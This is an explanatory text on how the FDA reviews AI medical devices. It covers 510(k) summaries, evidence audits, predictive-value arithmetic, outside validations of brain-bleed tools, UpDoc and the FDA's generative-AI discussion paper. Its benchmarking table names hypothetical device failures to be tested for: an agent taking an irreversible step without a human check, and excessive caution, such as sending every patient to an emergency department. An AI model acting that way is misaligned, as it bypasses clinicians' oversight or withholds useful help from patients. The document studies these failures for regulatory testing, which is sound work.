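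Two companies announced in 2026 that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device designation to their software for drafting radiology reports. Aidoc's First Read drafts preliminary report text from chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The Australian company Harrison.ai followed in November with *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation means that the FDA considers a product promising, but it does not establish that the product works or allow the company to sell it.

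### Reading a public 510(k) summary

The FDA's 510(k) database links to a summary for most cleared devices. Many of these summaries are under ten pages, and a clinician can find the important parts in a few minutes. The table uses the summary for Scaida.

| What to look for | What mlHealth 360 reported |
|---|---|
| Indications for use | Flags suspected bleeds on head CT scans without contrast, in patients aged 22 and over; not for diagnosis |
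| Test population | 294 stored scans from three US institutions; 64% showed a bleed |
| Reference standard | Readings by three neuroradiologists, with the most experienced breaking ties |
| Sensitivity | 86.7% (95% confidence interval 81.1% to 90.8%) |
| Specificity | 88.7% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 93.4%) |
| Predicate | InferRead CT Stroke.AI |

The indications come first because they determine whether the rest is relevant. The minimum age of 22 is easy to overlook. An emergency department would treat a 19-year-old with a head injury as an adult, but that patient is outside the indications for this device.

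The test population deserves the closest reading. Only 15% of the patients were aged 40 or under. About half the scans came from GE scanners, 37% from Toshiba and 10% from Siemens, so the test provides no evidence about Philips scanners. One of the three institutions had also supplied images for developing the software, which may have inflated the results there. Around 14 of the 188 bleeds were epidural, a type that can kill quickly, and the company did not publish sensitivity by bleed type.

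The reference standard is what the company treated as the right answer, which here was the opinion of three experts on the same images. That is sensible for a triage tool, which is meant to flag what a specialist would want to see, but a scan would count as normal if all three missed a bleed.

The confidence intervals show how much the results might have varied with a different sample of scans. mlHealth 360's self-imposed goal was to keep the lower end of both intervals above 80%, which it met by about one percentage point.

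The accuracy figures also need adjusting for the hospital's own patients. Nearly two-thirds of the test scans showed a bleed, far more than any emergency department would see. In the test, 163 of the software's 175 flags (93%) were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only 46% of flags would be correct in the emergency department described earlier, where one scan in ten shows a bleed, and 14% in the outpatient clinic, where one in fifty does.

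The predicate is worth looking up if the summary leaves gaps. In this case, the InferRead summary does include a timing comparison. It cannot show that Scaida saves time, but a hospital can use it to ask the vendor about Scaida's timing.

Companies use the term "clinical testing" differently in their summaries, so the label can mislead readers who don't check what a company did. mlHealth 360 wrote under "Clinical Tests" that it had not conducted any, although it had tested its software on patients' scans. The company classed that study as non-clinical because the study used stored images and did not involve patients under treatment. Brainomix described its comparison with radiologists' readings as clinical testing.

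### The proposal to exempt some radiology AI

In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from the 510(k) requirement: triage tools, tools that detect abnormalities, tools that help diagnose them, and tools that do both. The exemption would have covered only manufacturers that already had a clearance for a related product. These manufacturers would have had to monitor their devices after sale, train users and publish more information, and the special controls would still have applied. The ordinary 510(k) route would have remained open, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

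A company with a cleared brain-bleed triage tool could have started selling a triage tool for collapsed lungs without first showing the FDA any test results.

In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and estimated that AI helps with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks, much less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. The company blamed regulation for the gap. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes a passage describing the US process as "burdensome and ill-suited" to technology that changes so quickly.

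A lack of authorised products is unlikely to be the main reason hospitals still use AI for so few tasks. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025 alone. The review process may still limit use somewhat, since a company that adds a tenth finding to a working product has to prepare a tenth submission.

The petition drew more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover more than small changes and would let entirely new products, built on new methods and data, into clinical use without review. The American College of Radiology asked for tighter conditions if the FDA went ahead, including narrower eligibility and a way for the FDA to see which exempted devices were in use, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

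The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, so these products still need a 510(k). The law treats a petition as granted if the agency does not respond within 180 days, and that deadline was less than three weeks away. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency argued that an exemption would be against the public interest and that it had no legal power to grant one.

In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey describes why the FDA rejected the exemption. The agency did not accept that one clearance proves a company can develop the next product well, since a new condition needs different data, a different reference standard and different clinical expertise. The agency's own files also showed that every submission it cleared over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software had first been put on hold, in each case partly because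 of problems with the performance testing. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorised product.

This is the strongest evidence in the dispute because it bears directly on the petition's main assumption. But a hold means only that the FDA wanted more information before deciding, and some of the problems may have been paperwork gaps that would never have affected a patient.

Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less accurate, because they look at the same images. The FDA replied that radiologists often can't tell whether the software is right when they read the scan. If software marks a spot on a mammogram as suspicious, it may take a biopsy to find out whether the software was right, and by then a false alarm has already put the patient through a procedure.

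The FDA recommended predetermined change control plans for companies that want to update products more quickly. These plans would help a manufacturer improve a device it already sells. Harrison.ai had asked to launch new devices without review, which the plans would not allow.

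## What evidence cleared devices rest on

For most AI devices, the only public account of premarket testing is the summary that the manufacturer writes and the FDA publishes. Several research groups have reviewed hundreds of these summaries to find out how companies test their devices and on which patients.

### What the audits found

*Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, reviewed 1,016 devices on the FDA's list, of which 96.5% had reached the market through a 510(k), 3% through De Novo and under 1% through a PMA. The abstract gives the cutoff date as May 2025, but the results section gives December 2024, which fits better with another team's count of 1,247 devices by July 2025. The proportions have hardly changed since. By the end of 2025, 1,376 of 1,430 devices (96%) had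 come through a 510(k), according to a newer study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

Fewer than a fifth of the devices in the first review had summaries that mentioned prospective testing, in which researchers plan a study and then collect data from new patients. Retrospective testing uses data that hospitals have stored. About 16% of the devices had summaries with no detail about the AI.

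Lin, Jain and colleagues read the summaries of 691 devices and searched for published studies of each one (*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Windecker, Baj and colleagues checked 903 devices for a clinical performance study and for separate results by sex and age (*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 2025).

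In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to extract similar information from 1,227 summaries. The model's answers matched those of human readers at least 85% of the time on whether a test was prospective or took place at more than one site. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of six qualities in summaries from 2021 to 2025. One was fairness, which a company could show by comparing results between groups of patients or by trying to reduce bias.

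The table also includes the search of trial registries by Lunde and colleagues, described earlier. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Audit | Sample | Prospective testing | More than one site | Patient groups | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices, to July 2023 | 53 (8%) | – | 31 (4%) gave demographics | 3 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 devices, to August 2024 | 53 (6%) | – | 145 (16%) gave results by sex, 117 (13%) by age | – |
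| Li and colleagues | 1,227 summaries, to July 2025 | About 10% | Rose from 20% to over 50% | – | – |
| Salih and colleagues | 519 summaries, 2021 to 2025 | – | 174 (34%), including other outside testing | 130 (25%) gave evidence on fairness | – |
| Lunde and colleagues | 1,357 devices, to December 2025 | 34 (3%) had a registered trial | – | 9 of the 34 trials gave subgroup results | 3 |

Prospective testing is uncommon in all of these audits, and Li and colleagues found that its share stayed at about 10% throughout the period they studied. Testing at several sites has become much more common. Salih and colleagues report a lower figure for multi-site testing than Li and colleagues, even though Salih's team also counted tests on outside data. Their figure excludes 586 summaries that they judged to contain no relevant evidence, and as a share of all 1,105 summaries it would be only 16%. This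 is so far below Li and colleagues' estimate that the keyword search Salih's team used probably missed some multi-site studies.

The tests are often small. Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 among the summaries that gave one, with a range from 5 to 374,160.

Few companies describe their test patients. Of the 31 summaries with demographic information, 13 described a study in which fewer than 20% of participants belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. But reporting is improving. Companies assessed demographic bias for 19% of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 3% of earlier ones.

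Published research only partly fills the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* covers 545 validation studies of radiology products, of which only 77 reported both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's results for that group.

Evidence about patients' health is rarer still. Lin and colleagues found three summaries that reported patient outcomes, such as survival. Lunde and colleagues searched outside the summaries and also found three devices with such evidence. Of the 34 trials in their search, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another proxy for health. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

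### What a summary can leave out

These audits rely on public summaries, so they cannot show that a device went untested. The summaries that Li and colleagues analysed averaged 11 pages, while a full submission often runs to hundreds. The FDA may have seen a prospective study or a breakdown by age that the company left out of the public version. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as do Salih and colleagues, who note that when evidence is missing, the company may not have done the work or may not have reported it. More than half of the summaries in Lin and colleagues' sample did not specify whether the data were prospective or retrospective, so the true share of prospective studies could be higher than 8%.

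The wording of the summaries can also obscure testing on patients' data. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and an explicit statement that there had been none for 218 (24%). The remaining summaries had neither. But the makers of some of those 218 devices may have tested their software on real patients' data and called the work non-clinical, as mlHealth 360 did with Scaida.

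The audits also count very different products together. The FDA's list includes whole scanners in which AI is one feature among many, and nobody would expect a company to run a survival trial for each one. A product that the FDA has cleared several times can appear more than once.

The audits are better evidence of what a clinician or hospital can find out about a device before using it, which is often very little. Only 24% of the summaries in Lin and colleagues' sample gave the device's sensitivity, and 22% gave its specificity. Whether a clinical study is reported may also be linked to safety. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of devices without one.

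### From accuracy to alarms

A device's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are right. As the earlier brain-bleed example showed, this value depends partly on prevalence, the share of scanned patients who have the condition. Only 6% of the summaries in Lin and colleagues' sample included it.

A hospital can work out its own figure. For example, two hospitals might each run a brain-bleed tool on 1,000 scans. The tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it is slightly less specific than the one in the earlier example. Bleeds appear on 20% of scans at the first hospital and 2% at the second.

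At the first hospital, 200 scans show a bleed. The tool flags 90% of them, giving 180 true alarms and 20 misses. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 800 scans that show no bleed, giving 80 false alarms and leaving 720 scans correctly unflagged. The second hospital's figures are calculated the same way.

| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Missed bleeds | 20 | 2 |
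| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Correctly unflagged | 720 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |
| False discovery rate | 80 ÷ 260 = 31% | 98 ÷ 116 = 84% |
| False omission rate | 20 ÷ 740 = 2.7% | 2 ÷ 884 = 0.2% |

The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are wrong, so it and the positive predictive value always add up to 100%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that do contain a bleed. (A later section describes what happened when researchers gave these two rates to mock jurors.)

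People often confuse the false discovery rate with the false positive rate, which is the share of normal scans that the tool flags. The false positive rate here is 10% at both hospitals, so a vendor's promise of that rate can be true even when a radiologist at the second hospital rightly complains that five alarms in six are wrong.

Hospitals with a different prevalence can quickly estimate the chance that an alarm is correct. Dividing the sensitivity by the false positive rate gives 90 ÷ 10 = 9, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a bleed by nine. At 20% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:4 before the scan to 9:4 after an alarm, which is a 69% chance of a bleed. At 2% prevalence, they rise from 1:49 to 9:49, which is a 16% chance.

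A low false omission rate can be falsely reassuring. At the second hospital, where 2% of patients have a bleed, a program that never raised an alarm would miss every bleed and still have a false omission rate of 2%. Sensitivity matters more for a patient with a bleed, and this tool misses one bleed in ten at either hospital.

*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), estimates that 40% to 50% of alarms are false among unselected emergency patients. It also estimates that fewer than 2% of unflagged scans in a typical emergency department contain a bleed, and argues that radiologists can therefore confidently give those scans lower priority. That conclusion goes too far, because the few patients whose bleeds the software missed would wait longer than they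 do now, and the FDA's reasoning for triage tools depends on radiologists continuing to read unflagged scans as usual.

### Why two hospitals get different results

The share of a device's alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is among the patients scanned, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* describes a program that looks for signs of a blocked brain artery. In a group drawn largely from specialist stroke centres, 105 of 159 patients had a blockage and 92% of the program's alerts were correct. At the same sensitivity and specificity, an estimated 71.5% of alerts would be correct if 30% of patients had a blockage. In a broader group of consecutive patients at one hospital, sensitivity and specificity held steady and the share of correct alerts fell, as expected.

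Sensitivity and specificity can change too, because they are averages over the patients in a test, and some patients are harder for the software than others. A large bleed is easier to find than a small one, and a calcium deposit in an older brain can look like blood. Scanners and their settings also affect the image the software receives. A company that tests on younger patients or larger bleeds may therefore publish figures that an ordinary emergency department cannot reproduce, even if it ran the test honestly.

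### When outsiders tested the devices

A Danish hospital found a large gap for one brain-bleed tool. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.0 of RAPID ICH on 844 consecutive head scans of adult emergency department patients. Two senior neuroradiologists decided which scans showed a bleed, and found 63 (7.5%).

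| | Figures in the FDA clearance, as the study quotes them | Danish hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.9% | 87.3% (95% confidence interval 76.5% to 94.4%) |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 74.0% (95% confidence interval 70.8% to 77.1%) |

The small drop in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because the confidence interval includes the original figure, but the drop in specificity is far too large to be explained that way. The tool raised 55 true alarms and 203 false alarms, so only 21% of its alarms were correct. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans did better on both measures, with 95.2% sensitivity and 90.8% specificity.

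Low prevalence explains only part of this result. If the tool had matched its clearance figures on these patients, it would have raised about 57 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 56% of its alarms would have been correct. The drop from 56% to 21% is mostly due to the tool's lower specificity on these patients.

The neuroradiologists could explain most of the false alarms. The tool apparently flagged thickened brain lining as blood on 71 scans and harmless calcium deposits as blood on 58, and tumours or the effects of surgery accounted for another 24. Calcium deposits become more common with age, and half of the patients were over 67. The study covers one hospital, one Siemens scanner and one resident, so the same version might perform better or worse at another hospital.

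Results can also differ between two outside tests. *SpineMAE*, a paper about a different program, lists two studies of Aidoc's commercial tool for finding neck fractures in a table. The tool's sensitivity was 55% in one study and 76% in the other, and its specificity was 94% and 97%, respectively. Clinicians who read only the second study would expect the tool to miss about a quarter of patients with fractures, but it might miss nearly half.

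A study by Yedevalli and colleagues, cited by Antulov and colleagues, found more encouraging results for version 3.0 of the same brain-bleed tool. In a group where 10.7% of scans showed a bleed, sensitivity was 96.2% and specificity 99.5%, close to the 96.8% and 100% in that version's clearance. The low prevalence makes this a fairly realistic test, and the results suggest that the manufacturer had fixed much of the problem.

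*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from studies of FDA-authorised brain-bleed tools. Average sensitivity was 90.7% and specificity 95.8%, similar to the figures in the 510(k) summaries described earlier. So the accuracy of these tools does not generally drop sharply outside the studies submitted to the FDA. But a good average can include a poor result like the Danish one, and a hospital cannot know how well a tool will perform there without testing it on its own scans, which a later section covers.

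### Whether stored images are enough

People who want more evidence disagree about how much to require and for which devices. Loganathan and colleagues would require clinical testing for algorithms whose performance changes over time. Lin and colleagues suggest a separate regulatory system for AI devices, with stricter standards for study design. Lunde and colleagues, who go furthest, want the FDA to require manufacturers to register prospective trials for every class II and class III AI device before clearance.

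Relying on stored images is reasonable for a moderate-risk tool, partly because researchers can select scans so that the test includes many bleeds. mlHealth 360's test of Scaida included 188, and at 2% prevalence a company would have to collect about 9,400 new scans to find that many. The Danish study used consecutive scans, which included only 63 bleeds, so its estimate of sensitivity is imprecise.

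Software also changes faster than researchers can finish a trial, as Lunde and colleagues acknowledge. The Danish team tested the version in use in 2021, but the manufacturer had reached version 3.0 by the time the study appeared in January 2026.

Trials that measure death or disability would also have to be very large. Lunde and colleagues propose at least 2,000 patients. Suppose a trial of a brain-bleed tool enrols 2,000 emergency patients, 10% of whom have a bleed, and uses the tool for half of them. Each group would include about 100 patients with a bleed. If 30 died with usual care and 25 died with the tool, chance could easily explain the difference. The other 1,800 patients would add information about false alarms but almost none about whether faster detection saves lives.

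The argument for trials is that an accurate result benefits a patient only if someone acts on it. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises a prospective study by Savage and colleagues of 9,954 head scans at one centre that used Aidoc's tool for detecting brain bleeds. The tool was reasonably accurate, with a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 94.3%. Yet the average turnaround time was 147.1 minutes with the tool and 149.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists' sensitivity was about the same either way, at 98.6% and 98.9%.

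The timing comparison in Aidoc's 510(k) summary, described earlier, suggested a saving of more than an hour. The two studies timed different things, and a hospital with longer queues might benefit more. But a test on stored images could not have shown how little the alerts changed turnaround time at this centre.

Lunde and colleagues attribute the lack of trials partly to financial incentives. Investors reward a company for obtaining clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device even if no one has shown that it helps patients. A company that pays for a trial therefore takes a risk that its competitors can avoid. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare AI devices with other devices, so the shortage of trials may affect 510(k) devices in general.

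The detailed proposal from Lunde and colleagues would phase in the evidence requirements. Before clearance, companies would test their devices on varied stored data and report who the patients were. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work. Large outcome trials would come afterwards rather than being required before sale.

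For a triage tool, the middle step would probably add the most. A few hundred patients are enough to show whether staff respond to alerts and how many false alarms they get, and the stored images can still provide the precise estimate of sensitivity. The case for a full outcome trial is stronger when software rules out a disease or directs treatment, because a radiologist may no longer read every scan and catch what the software misses.

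## How devices built on generative AI are reviewed

The tests described so far rely on a limited set of right answers. The brain-bleed tool either flags a scan or doesn't, so its manufacturer can count the errors. A generative AI device produces new text, speech or images, usually with a large language model, and a patient can say almost anything to it. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, quotes the FDA's concern that methods developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these products.

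### Why open-ended output is hard to test

The same question can produce a different reply on a second attempt or when the patient words it slightly differently, so a correct reply in testing doesn't guarantee a correct one in use.

Generative AI devices also have no single accuracy figure. If a patient describes chest pain and the software names the likely cause but omits the advice to call an ambulance, a grader could mark the reply right on the cause and dangerously wrong on the advice. The risk of a serious error also grows with the length of the conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of containing one, a conversation of 20 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

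The manufacturer of a generative AI device often doesn't control the underlying model. Many products use a foundation model, a general-purpose AI system that another company trains and updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that the manufacturer may know little about the model's training, limitations or updates. A device that passed its tests in March could behave differently in April because the developer changed which questions the model refuses to answer.

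### UpDoc: a conversation around a fixed calculation

UpDoc, a product for adults with type 2 diabetes, shows that software with a language model can be cleared under the existing system. The FDA received the submission on 29 September 2025 and cleared the product on 23 December, according to the agency's database, *510(k) Premarket Notification*. The company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026. It described UpDoc as the first software as a medical device to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

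The product helps patients adjust their insulin between appointments. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes two services behind the patient's app, a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. The summary never uses the term "language model", so readers have to combine it with the company's statements to work out what the model does. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics infers that the model handles the conversation with the patient and turns the answers into structured data, from which fixed rules calculate the dose.

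| Step | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|
| Choose the insulin, starting dose, maximum dose, glucose target and adjustment rule | Health care provider |
| Ask for glucose readings, symptoms and missed doses, and record the answers | Conversation Service, probably with a language model |
| Calculate the next dose | Clinical Service, using the provider's rule |
| Take the insulin | Patient |

The FDA's conditions for later changes support this reading. Every change under UpDoc's predetermined change control plan must keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning the same data always produce the same dose.

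This division of tasks made a 510(k) possible. The company's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier product that also calculates insulin doses under a provider's instructions. The FDA found that the two products had the same intended use, kinds of user and settings, and it classed UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. If the language model had chosen the dose itself, the device would probably have raised different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company might have needed a De Novo request.

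The fixed calculation stops the model from inventing a dose, but the model could still record a wrong fact.

**Example – A misheard reading**

A provider's plan raises the insulin dose when the average of three morning glucose readings is above 130 mg/dL. A patient's readings are 112, 110 and 108, which average 110, so the dose should stay the same. The software records the last reading as 180 instead of 108, raising the average to 134. The Clinical Service applies the rule correctly to the wrong average and tells the patient to take more insulin, which could push the patient's glucose dangerously low.

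The provider's maximum dose would limit the harm from a wrongly recorded reading, and the software could ask the patient to confirm each reading. But the FDA's summary gives no figure for how often the Conversation Service makes this error. Under clinical studies, the summary has only "Not applicable". The FDA relied on software documentation and on usability studies in which patients and providers carried out the critical tasks, but it published no numbers from those studies. A clinic considering UpDoc should ask the company for the error rate, including the rate for patients whose accents speech software handles poorly.

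A randomised trial at Stanford, published in 2023, found some evidence of benefit. Digital Health Insights reports that patients reached their optimal insulin dose sooner and had better glucose control than with standard care. However, the trial ended in December 2022, and Innolitics dates the company's first public statements about large language models to January 2024, so the trial may have tested a different kind of voice software from the one on sale.

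Not everyone counts UpDoc as a generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 briefing found that the FDA had not authorised any such devices, and in September MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. This is easy to conclude from the FDA's public documents, which describe a dose calculator with a conversational interface. UpDoc is a generative AI device if the product is classified as a whole, but the function that calculates the dose is not generative.

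### The FDA's two-axis risk framework

The FDA set out its early thinking on these products in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper isn't draft guidance and doesn't change policy. The agency left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

Formal rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. Until then, companies will look to individual FDA decisions, such as the one on UpDoc.

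The proposed framework places each function on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, with four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing a person to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk. Advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides words. The table places three products on the axes. The first two placements are inferences, and the third follows an FDA example.

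| Product | Independence | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Software that drafts a chest X-ray report for a radiologist | Gives information, but becomes directive if it recommends follow-up | Limited for an old rib fracture, severe for a collapsed lung |
| UpDoc | Directs the patient to take a dose | Severe, because too much insulin can kill |
| Software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Fully autonomous | Severe, because the drug can cause bleeding in the brain |

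The X-ray software is the hardest to place because its position on both axes can change from one patient to the next. A chatbot's position can also change within a conversation, for example if it begins with general facts about headaches and ends by telling the patient which tablet to take. The FDA would therefore consider how a conversation might realistically develop, and would give little weight to a line such as "talk to your doctor" if the rest of the reply tells the patient what to do.

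The FDA is considering whether a function carries more risk when patients use it than when professionals do, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. This concern resembles the independent-review condition for decision support software. An advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), adds that the FDA raises the same question about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field.

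Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the framework to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm. On this view, independence is a proxy for likelihood, since an error is more likely to reach the patient when nobody checks the output. This is a reasonable rough guide, but an autonomous function that rarely makes mistakes could be safer than an unreliable one whose output a tired clinician approves without reading.

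Covington notes that the framework doesn't settle which functions are devices, so it remains unclear whether general chatbots are devices. It also doesn't show how positions on the two axes correspond to classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each position would require.

### Testing a device for competence

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to premarket review. Medical schools and licensing boards cannot test a doctor on every possible patient, so they test a range of skills and then watch the doctor practise. The FDA would assess software in a similar way, in two stages.

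The first stage, benchmarking, would test the finished device, including its instructions and safeguards, on a large number of cases. Testing the foundation model alone would not be enough. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might test, which fall into four groups.

| Group | What testers would check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, expressing uncertainty | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
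| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs and groups of patients | Changing the advice when the patient rewords the question |
| Agentic conduct | Planning several steps and using other software | Taking an irreversible step without a human check |

Excessive caution is also a failure. Software that sent every patient to an emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would cause needless tests and anxiety, and patients would eventually stop trusting it.

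The manufacturer would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance, and experts independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer would judge the device's answers. The FDA leaves open the option of using a language model as the judge if it meets the same standard of independence, which would make it affordable to grade thousands of answers. But if the judge and the device learned from similar text, they may make the same mistakes, so human experts would still need to check a sample.

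The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test the device with real patients or in realistic conditions. The FDA lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on stored information from real patients.
2. Shadow deployment runs it in a working clinic without letting its output affect care.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors who play patients.
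4. Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge the device's output in real cases.
5. A prospective study follows new patients, sometimes with random assignment.

The amount of evidence would depend on the risk, and the agency doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study. For a product like UpDoc, a shadow deployment could compare the readings patients gave with those the software recorded, and actors could test how the software responds to someone confused by low blood glucose.

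The FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes, which matter when serious errors are rare. If testers find no dangerous replies in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, the approximate upper limit of a 95% confidence interval (3 divided by 300). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous reply. Even at 0.1%, a product that handled 100,000 conversations a year would give dangerous replies in about 100 of them.

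### How far the comparison with doctors holds

Reviewing a generative AI device can be compared to assessing a clinician, since any test covers only a sample of the situations that arise in practice. Testing several skills under varied conditions reveals more about a conversational product than one accuracy figure would, and supervised practice can expose failures that an exam misses. The comparison is also a reason to test the device again after it is on the market.

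Passing an exam is a weaker reason to trust a device than to trust a doctor. Examiners can infer a lot from a doctor's correct answers because someone who can manage a complicated case can usually manage a simple one. Language models fail less predictably, and one that handles a complicated case may still get a simple one wrong. The model's training data may also have included public test questions. Innolitics reports that the FDA recognises this problem, known as data contamination.

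A developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a qualified doctor is still the same person the following week. A doctor's mistaken belief about a drug affects that doctor's patients, but the same error in a widely used model could affect patients on the same day in every hospital that uses it.

The FDA has suggested judging a device's open-ended answers against the consensus of a clinician panel or "a median clinician in practice". A device that only matched the median clinician could give worse advice to patients whose current clinicians are better than that. The median standard makes more sense for patients who would otherwise see no clinician.

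The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, argues in *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* that AI can support medical practice but does not itself practise medicine. Unlike a doctor, a model cannot be disciplined by a medical board or sued by a patient, so people and companies must remain answerable for it.

Lenz is sceptical for a more practical reason. She argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation closely resemble verification and validation, which device manufacturers already carry out, and that the new names may cause confusion. She adds that the FDA hasn't explained how a manufacturer should define what a generative device must do, although the pass marks depend on that definition. This is a serious gap, because a manufacturer can set undemanding requirements and legitimately meet them.

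### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmark tests periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for performance drift. Other AI software might also monitor the device, though that software would need testing too.

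Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version of the software at one time, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics is paid to help such companies reach the market, but it is right that a premarket study cannot detect later updates to the model. The exchange would put the first patients at risk, because they would use the product before anyone knew how often it failed. It therefore suits functions with limited consequences much better than insulin dosing.

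The FDA may be slow to adopt the idea. Lenz says earlier guidance already allowed data collected after a device goes on sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

Monitoring is especially important when another company controls the model. The FDA asks how a manufacturer should detect changes to the model, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A contract might require notice before an update or let the manufacturer keep using a fixed version. UpDoc's change control plan covers changes such as new insulin products and additional languages, but doesn't list a change of language model.

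Another idea is for the developer of a foundation model to voluntarily send the FDA a confidential file, which might describe the model's training data, known failures and update policy. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective. But the FDA acknowledges that a developer that sells mainly to other industries has little reason to disclose so much.

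The agency asks separately about agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps or use other software. An agent that controls an insulin pump would be a device, but one that books appointments may not be. Errors can build up from step to step, and a clinician who sees only the result may not notice which step went wrong. Utah has already allowed a trial of autonomous prescription renewal, which a later section discusses.

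### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Provider groups want technology companies, rather than doctors, to be held accountable for a device's safety and performance because, they argue, the companies are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an obvious interest in limiting their members' liability. Their argument is sound for testing before sale, since a family doctor cannot run thousands of test conversations. It is weaker after sale, because the clinic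 may be the first to learn that a patient was harmed.

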